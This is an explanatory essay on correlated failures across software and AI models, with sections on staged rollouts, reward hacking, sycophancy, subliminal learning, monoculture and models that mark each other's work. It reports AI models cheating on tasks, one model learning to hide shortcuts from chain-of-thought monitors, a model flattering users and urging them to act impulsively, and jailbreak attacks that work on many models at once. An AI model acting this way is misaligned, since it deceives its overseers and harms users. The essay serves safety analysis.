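A flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every weapon of that type, so Scharre advised armed forces to add up the damage that all the weapons of a type operating at once could do. People also make fatal mistakes in war, but two people in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions. This gives an army of people some protection against mass failure, and Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake.

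Testing can reduce the number of flaws in software but can't eliminate them. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can in some cases reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain about 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of them may never matter, but every F-35 running that software has the same ones.

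Scharre's closest real example involves piloted aircraft. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line, according to a retired general who spoke on CNN. The crossing was predictable, but testing hadn't shown what the software would do there.

Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons was a forecast based on how software is copied. He wrote that such weapons "generally do not exist", and he had no record of them failing together. He also somewhat overstated how differently people behave. Soldiers share orders, training and intelligence, and a false report can send several units against the same wrong target. Knight and Leveson's students made identical programming mistakes without ever meeting. People can therefore share faults too, though much less than copies of a program do.

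Even with a shared flaw, the weapons may not all fail at the same moment. If one kind of civilian radar confuses them, only the weapons that encounter it will attack it, and commanders may have time to ground the rest. In a war, though, an enemy could look for whatever confuses the weapons and use it everywhere at once. Scharre lists hacking and this kind of manipulation as possible causes of a mass failure.

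A faulty weapon could cause problems without firing. Scharre compares one that has stopped obeying commands to "a mad guard dog", since nobody could safely go near it. If many of them failed over a wide area, they would resemble an accidental minefield.

### Spread from one agent to another

AI agents can pass a fault to one another, much as people pass on an infection. An agent might read a document that contains a harmful instruction, follow it, and repeat it in messages to other agents. It might also add a faulty software package to a shared project, from which other agents copy it into their own work. Whether the fault spreads depends on the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, which is the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them that accept the fault and pass it on. If an agent reaches ten others and one in 20 passes the fault on, the average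 is 0.5. Each round is then half the size of the one before, and an outbreak that starts with one agent affects about two in total before it dies out. If one in five passes it on, the average is 2, and the tenth round alone affects about 1,000 agents. Growth slows only when most of the agents within reach already have the fault. Running the same model everywhere makes the result more extreme, because a harmful instruction will probably work on either most of the copies or almost none. A firm can lower the average by limiting which agents may contact each other, checking new packages, or having a person approve outgoing messages. An outbreak dies out if the average is below 1, so the firm doesn't have to block every transmission.

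### Trying an update on a few machines first

The usual defence against a bad update is a staged rollout, in which the supplier releases the update to a few machines first and widens the release only if they keep working. How well this works depends on how often the fault shows itself. If it crashes a share p of machines and the supplier tries the update on n machines chosen at random, then

chance of seeing at least one crash = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

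Suppose a fault crashes 1 machine in 1,000. A trial on 1,000 machines has a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and a trial on 5,000 has about a 99 per cent chance. An immediate release to a fleet of 10 million would crash about 10,000 machines, whereas the trial on 5,000 would crash about five.

| How many machines the fault crashes during the trial | Trial on 100 | Trial on 1,000 | Trial on 5,000 |
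|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Certain to catch it | Certain | Certain |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| None, because the trigger comes later | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CrowdStrike's failure belongs in both the top row and the bottom one. CrowdStrike did not release the file of 19 July in stages. The file crashed computers so reliably that a trial on a dozen of them would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But the underlying fault, a mismatch between 20 and 21 fields, had arrived in February with version 7.11, which CrowdStrike did release in stages. The fault went undetected at every stage and had no effect for 142 days, because no file used the last field until the one on 19 July.

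Suppliers can therefore protect themselves better by releasing everything in stages, including data files and settings. But a staged release won't reveal a fault set off by an outside event, such as a power cut or a particular date, unless the event happens during the trial. A robotaxi trial in San Francisco could have gone perfectly for months if the traffic signals worked throughout. To find a fault like that, engineers have to think of the event and then create it themselves, for instance by cutting a test car's connection or switching off the signals on a test track.

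The length of a trial matters as much as its size. Suppose a fault crashes each machine about once in 1,000 days of use. A one-hour trial on 1,000 machines would have a 4 per cent chance of catching it, and a full-day trial would have a 63 per cent chance. CrowdStrike now adds what it calls "bake-in time" after each stage to collect data before starting the next.

The formula also assumes that the trial machines resemble the rest of the fleet. If a fault affects only an old printer driver that hospitals use, a supplier could try the update on thousands of its own office computers without seeing a crash.

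Trials can also miss faults in AI agents, because an agent's mistakes often don't look like failures. A supplier can count the computers that crash, because they drop off the network, but an agent that pays one invoice in 1,000 to the wrong account will report that all its payments went through. A trial of 5,000 payments would almost certainly include a wrong one, but the supplier would find the fault only if somebody checked the payments against the invoices.

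### The pressure to patch quickly

The supplier of a security update may not have much time to test it. Suppose a supplier has a million unprotected machines, and attackers are breaking into 1 per cent of them each day. If the supplier delays the patch for two days to test it, attackers will get into about 20,000 machines. If the untested patch has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing every machine, releasing it immediately would crash 10,000 on average, so the supplier may reasonably decide to skip the trial. But if the patch did fail, all million machines would go down together. If the attackers were ten times slower, they would get into only about 2,000 machines during the delay, and the trial would be the better choice.

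AI is making this decision harder, as explained in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from November 2026. AI tools are finding many more flaws that need patches. In the weeks before the report, they helped uncover serious ones in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. According to Google, attackers have also started using language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. If so, a staged rollout can create a risk, since attackers may be able to study the patch once the first machines receive it, while the others are still unprotected.

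The report followed a week of outages in mid-November. Microsoft's e-mail and workplace tools failed around the world. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems within the next few days.

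The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own outage. Large organisations often have computer failures, so a few are bound to fall in the same week now and then.

The outage most clearly connected with hurried patching was at the NSA, which lost a classified internal network. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after organisations patched the PHP flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. Apple blamed its outage on an internal update, but did not say that the update was a security patch or that anyone had rushed it. The week therefore provides one fairly good example of an urgent patch causing an outage, and little evidence about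 how common this is.

Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer. The defect had apparently been in place for months before a server upgrade exposed it, so haste in November can't explain how it got there.

Even an urgent patch can usually wait for a very short trial, because the faults that crash every machine are the quickest to show up. In the million-machine example, a ten-minute delay would let attackers into about 70 machines. A ten-minute trial would probably have caught CrowdStrike's file but could not have caught a defect like Microsoft's.

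## How an error in training reaches every copy of a model

A file triggered CrowdStrike's fault, so people could restore a crashed computer by deleting that file. A fault that an AI model acquires in training is harder to locate. It may begin with one wrong line in the training code, but that code stays with the developer, and the deployed copies contain only the resulting weights.

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model answers a task, a scoring system gives the answer a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping model like this, and a slip in the scoring code gives full marks whenever the model labels a handwritten invoice as already paid. At first the model does so for one handwritten invoice in 100. If each round of training raises the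 odds by 10 per cent, then after k rounds

odds of the wrong label = (1/99) × 1.1ᵏ

The model mislabels about 54 per cent of handwritten invoices after 50 rounds, and over 99 per cent after 100. Real training is less regular, but a small scoring advantage can build up in much the same way.

A programmer who finds the slip can correct it in a minute, but the correction affects only future training. In the finished model, the habit with handwritten invoices is spread over many weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so nobody can delete it like a line of code. The developer has to train the model further or go back to an older one. Meanwhile, every copy has the habit, and a test that uses only printed invoices won't reveal it.

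Real models learn to exploit faulty scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Models from several other companies cheated at least 10 per cent of the time. Even the low rates matter when many agents are running. If 10,000 agents each had five opportunities to cheat a day, a rate of 0.8 per cent would produce 400 cases daily, and 4.1 per cent would produce about 2,000. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios designed to detect it.

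### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor it, often with another model, because it can reveal that a model is about to take a shortcut, such as adding a special case to pass a test instead of fixing the program.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

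For example, to use invented numbers, suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average because it sometimes fails, and the scoring system deducts 5 points if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. A mentioned shortcut then earns 5 points, less than an honest attempt. An unmentioned one still earns all 10, so training favours it.

Someone who judged Google's run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Most ordinary bugs make some measurement worse, which is how engineers find them. This error improved the measurement that engineers would probably have used to look for cheating. A longer trial with the same measurement would not have exposed it, so Google had to count the shortcuts in some other way.

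The company gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its safety report as saying that Google also avoids using "monitor outputs as a training signal". This policy is sensible, but Google's accident happened because the training did something nobody intended. A policy can't prevent that unless somebody checks what the scoring system receives.

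### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

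It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' feedback scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, then

advantage of the frank answer = 2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

The frank answer scores higher as long as w, the weight of feedback, is below 0.4. Two changes that each raise w from zero to 0.25 would pass when tested separately, but together they raise it to 0.5, so the flattering answer scores higher.

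OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small group of customers, a form of staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. That result was almost bound to be favourable, since the fault was that the model tried too hard to please users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

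Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification for its models already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. As with the code freeze that Jason Lemkin declared to his agent, the rule was written down, but nothing enforced it.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

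CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to repair their computers. OpenAI took days to recognise its fault, then repaired it without customers having to do anything. But the repair couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, such as sending an angry resignation letter.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even if the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy. These changes should catch a repeat of the same fault, but catching a different one may require a test that nobody has written yet.

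### One mistake in several models

A developer often reuses its training tasks and scoring programs from one model to the next, so an error can affect several models before anyone finds it. Anthropic accidentally let the scoring system see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. A scoring system that sees this reasoning may reward a model for reasoning that looks good, which can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

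A separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, in fewer than one episode in 10,000. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after that. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

Redwood suggests that someone could have found the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. The error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so a sample of that size would almost certainly have included an affected episode. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. But a developer can automate the search by changing only the reasoning in a training episode and checking whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most such errors would have taken one person a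 couple of weeks. Redwood is an outsider and made this estimate after the fault was known, but even ten times that effort would be small compared with the effort of training a leading model.

OpenAI later built an automatic detector, searched its past training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake in several recent models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scoring system judged 1.5 per cent of the training episodes. OpenAI compared scores given with and without access to the reasoning and found no measurable difference. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed about the same.

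Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts the company's conclusion that the error did little damage. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was a possible rare effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the scoring system penalised only those mentions, the penalty would apply in about 15 of every million training episodes. That is too few to change the averages, but leading models go through so much training that it might be enough to teach a model not to mention the goal. The reviewer put the chance of such an outcome at perhaps 3 per cent.

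Neither company found that these errors had caused harm. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on the chain of thought in its safety case, and that other parts of training may do more to make reasoning unreliable. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about shared faults, because two leading developers made the same kind of mistake, each in several models, and didn't notice it before it reached products.

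### From a model to its successor

Models also inherit habits through their training data. Developers commonly train a model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and existing models write some of those examples. If a faulty model writes them, the new model can learn the fault even after the developer has corrected the original scoring error.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a harmless case of this. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't look alarming, but it became much larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

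Most of the mentions of goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses. OpenAI had created a reward to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't.

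OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate with the personality off. The company thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favoured some answers that mentioned goblins, the model wrote more such answers, and OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning.

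In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions, and published a command that removes the instruction.

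This fault was unusually easy to trace because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. Even so, about four months passed between the first clear sign of the fault and the removal of its cause. A slight tendency to approve doubtful payments could spread in the same way without producing any word to search for.

Filtering may also fail, because a model can pass on a trait through examples that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed one copy of a small OpenAI model, the "teacher", to love owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained another copy, the "student", on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and over 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

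The researchers then used a teacher that was prone to harmful answers because it had been trained on insecure computer code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students of this teacher still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started training from the same weights. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step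 that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including those that affect its answers about owls. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs depend on them in a different way and the argument no longer applies.

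The calculation covers one small step and doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass on. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced the effect and found that slightly rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. The effect depended on a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. In all these experiments, researchers planted the trait on purpose and trained the student on one narrow kind of data. A developer that mixes examples from many sources might see a much weaker effect, or none.

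Still, the conditions necessary for subliminal learning can arise in ordinary development. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each made by further training an existing base model, and existing models had written some of the fine-tuning examples. Because of subliminal learning, deleting the suspicious examples may not be enough to clean such data. When models from different developers make the same mistakes, shared training data and methods are a likelier cause than subliminal learning.

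### When a developer can undo the error

The best reply to worries about shared faults is that a model trained centrally can also be repaired centrally. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. If as many people had been getting bad advice from a large profession, retraining its members would have taken months or years, and some would have refused. The reply is largely right when users notice the fault quickly and the model runs on its developer's own computers.

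Rolling back a model depends on having a good earlier version. GPT-4o's previous version had been out of use for only days and didn't have the fault to the same degree. But a customer couldn't have avoided Anthropic's scoring error by moving from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6, because the error occurred in the training of both. The later a developer detects a fault, the further back it has to go, and the more improvements and security fixes it loses. Customers will also have adapted their own software to the newer model, so going back may cause new failures.

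A developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but each user has to hear about it, install it and check that everything still works. In 2026 Google fixed several bugs in its downloadable model Gemma 4 and kept the same name for the new version. Users objected that it should have had a separate name, such as "Gemma 4.1", according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. These bugs may not have come from training, but keeping the same name after correcting a training error would cause the same confusion, because a firm that knows only that it runs "Gemma 4" couldn't tell whether it has the faulty weights. Many firms also train downloaded models further on their own data, and they would have to repeat that work on the corrected version.

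A fault can pass to later models even if the developer keeps its weights private. If a developer starts training a new model every two months and takes four months to find a fault, about two more models may have it by then. The developer can restart their training, at great expense, or release them with a partial remedy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Redwood Research is moderately concerned that such faults will be hard to fix because developers train new models substantially on the output of earlier, flawed ones. To remove a fault completely, a developer has to know which model wrote which training examples, so it must start recording this before it has any reason to think it will need the record.

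Changing a model's instructions is the quickest remedy, and OpenAI did this for both the flattery and the goblins. The change takes effect within minutes on every copy the developer runs, but it does not alter the weights, and it works only on a habit that someone has noticed and can describe.

Repairing a model by retraining it carries the risk that Google's accident exposed. If a developer finds that its agents take shortcuts and penalises every shortcut it can see, the agents may learn to take only the ones it can't. Every customer would then receive the less visible fault at once, along with test results suggesting that the problem has gone. To tell whether the agents have stopped taking shortcuts or are taking ones it can't see, the developer needs a measurement it didn't use in the repair, such as tasks whose results people check by hand.

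## How often different AI models make the same mistake

A firm worried about a fault in one developer's model can also buy another developer's model, then compare their answers or have one check the other's work. The second model has different weights, so a bug in the first developer's scoring code won't affect it. But even with no single fault connecting them, the two models may make the same mistakes, because developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, and some train their models on another company's output.

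### Why everyone may choose the same tool

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make the algorithm fail for all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such an event.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining applicant highest in its ranking. A firm can have its own staff rank the applicants, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking.

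To take an invented example, suppose there are two good applicants and a bad one. A firm's own staff rank the bad applicant first 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. The algorithm never ranks the bad applicant first, but does so second 55 per cent of the time and last 45 per cent. Staff and algorithm both order the two good applicants at random. A firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant is then:

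| | Rival's staff rank the applicants | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own staff rank the applicants | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then hires the bad applicant 27.5 per cent of the time instead of 26. The problem arises for whichever firm hires second, because it has to take the applicant in second place if both use the same ranking, and that applicant is the bad one more than half the time. With its own ranking, it can often still get its first choice.

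Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, given two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Even then, the harm occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a certain range. If the algorithm is only slightly better than people, the firms may not both adopt it, because one of them can do better with its own staff. Both firms benefit from sharing an algorithm that is nearly perfect.

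The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less in total. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking, although they also constructed cases in which the hires do more harm than good overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

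The incentives matter more than the size of the loss. Each firm would prefer a ranking its rival doesn't share, but the algorithm's greater accuracy outweighs this drawback, so neither firm can gain by going back to its own staff while the other keeps using the algorithm. A company choosing an AI model may be in much the same position.

### When every system fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at monoculture from the side of the applicants. They use the term *outcome homogenization* for the tendency of different decision-makers to fail the same people, and measure it as

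H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

For example, suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse about one reliable borrower in 1,000, and H is 1. If all three instead refuse one in 100, H is 10. If they use the same program, all three refuse the same one in ten, and H is 100.

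Bommasani and colleagues expected H to rise when systems share components such as training data. They trained sets of simple models on German credit records and American census data. Each model in a set predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in others, each learned from different people in the same population. Although the two kinds of set were about equally accurate, the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often.

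Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In one experiment, classifiers judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Those built on the same pretrained image model failed on the same people less often than those trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch all learned the quirks of that set of photographs, while the pretrained model had been trained on a much wider range of images. A buyer therefore can't tell how often two systems will fail together just by counting the parts they share.

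### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that hundreds of language models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
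|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a firm asks two models every question, compares their answers much as the Airbus A310 compared its two flap programs, and sends any disagreement to a member of staff. At the HELM rate, this check would miss 60 per cent of the questions that both models got wrong, because they would give the same wrong answer.

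Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, models with the same basic architecture also agreed more often, by about 8 points. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A customer would have gained almost nothing by buying a Google model as a backup for one from the company Writer, because the two gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

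More accurate models have fewer mistakes in common simply because they make fewer mistakes. If two models each get 30 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9 per cent. If two other models each get 5 per cent wrong, both will be wrong on at most 5 per cent, even if they make exactly the same mistakes. In that case, joint failures are rarer than in the first pair, but the second model is useless as a check because it is wrong on every question the first model gets wrong. In the first pair, the second model would be right on 70 per cent of the questions the first got wrong.

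### Models that mark each other's work

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a model's mark depends on how closely it resembles the marker. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. This scale corrects for that by setting 0 at the level of agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The maximum is 1, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

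Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but after adjustment for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the marker. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model from Meta, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

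Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explained how it arises. A marker that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates models better than itself, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

Similarity also matters when one model helps train another. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, using the smaller model in each pair to label training examples for the larger one. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 75.1 per cent, and rose most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before this training.

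The final experiment compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unclear. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the experiments measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's leading models are more alike than those of the models tested.

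### Which models fail separately

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests a way to find pairs of models that differ. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file-compression program to compare the models. If two texts share many patterns, a compressor can store them together in much less space than separately. They removed the differences that came only from which characters the texts contained, which left differences in how the models ordered those characters.

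They then tested the models on ten sets of questions unrelated to the prompts. In all ten sets, pairs of models that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The index of excess shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the most different, a drop of 48 per cent. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure, as the index was 0.141 for pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those whose answers were furthest apart.

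Even the most different models failed together more often than chance would predict. The overall association was modest, at −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody has yet shown that a team of models picked this way makes fewer mistakes. The method needs only the models' written answers, so a firm could still use it to rule out a backup that is nearly a copy of its main model.

### Shared errors in forecasts

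Models also share errors when they predict events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. For people, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

Correlation limits how much anyone gains by averaging forecasts. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, then

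variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by about 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Some of the correlation between the models' errors was unavoidable, however. Three forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although none had made a mistake. The comparison with people is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the earlier research used equally unpredictable questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

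Spiro also checked whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but also towards what actually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than any of the models, so it had little reason to copy them. An office worker who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may be easier to influence.

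People may already share some of the models' biases. Before ChatGPT, the community's errors varied by subject in a similar way to the models' errors. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned these biases from human writing, though the evidence is weak because it covers only five subjects. If Spiro is right, a person who checks a model's forecast may miss an error even if they have never relied on AI before.

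### One attack on many models

An attacker can make many models that share a weakness fail at once by sending them the same harmful input. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. If each attack worked on only one model, a group of eight models would require eight attacks.

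They measured this before and after the models received further training on the output of the same "teacher" models, first DeepSeek-R1 and then a Claude Opus model.

| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's output | After further training on Claude Opus's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

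These are averages over many harmful requests. The true numbers could be lower, because the search may have missed attacks that work on more models. The training probably passed on the teachers' weaknesses along with their abilities, as it can pass on other traits.

After a separate group of ten small models was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it took 15 per cent fewer attacks to break 85 per cent of the group. The models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by only 5.3 per cent, so testing one model at a time would have missed much of the damage.

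### How much agreement is too much

Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge the earlier measurements on this point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two of them had themselves worked on the earlier monoculture research, Raghavan on the hiring paper with Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg on the study by Kim and colleagues.

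Their main objection is that some questions are simply harder than others. They used a standard formula from educational testing,

chance of a correct answer = σ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that tempts most models counts as a difficult one. When they added difficulty to the calculation, most of the excess agreement on the two leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

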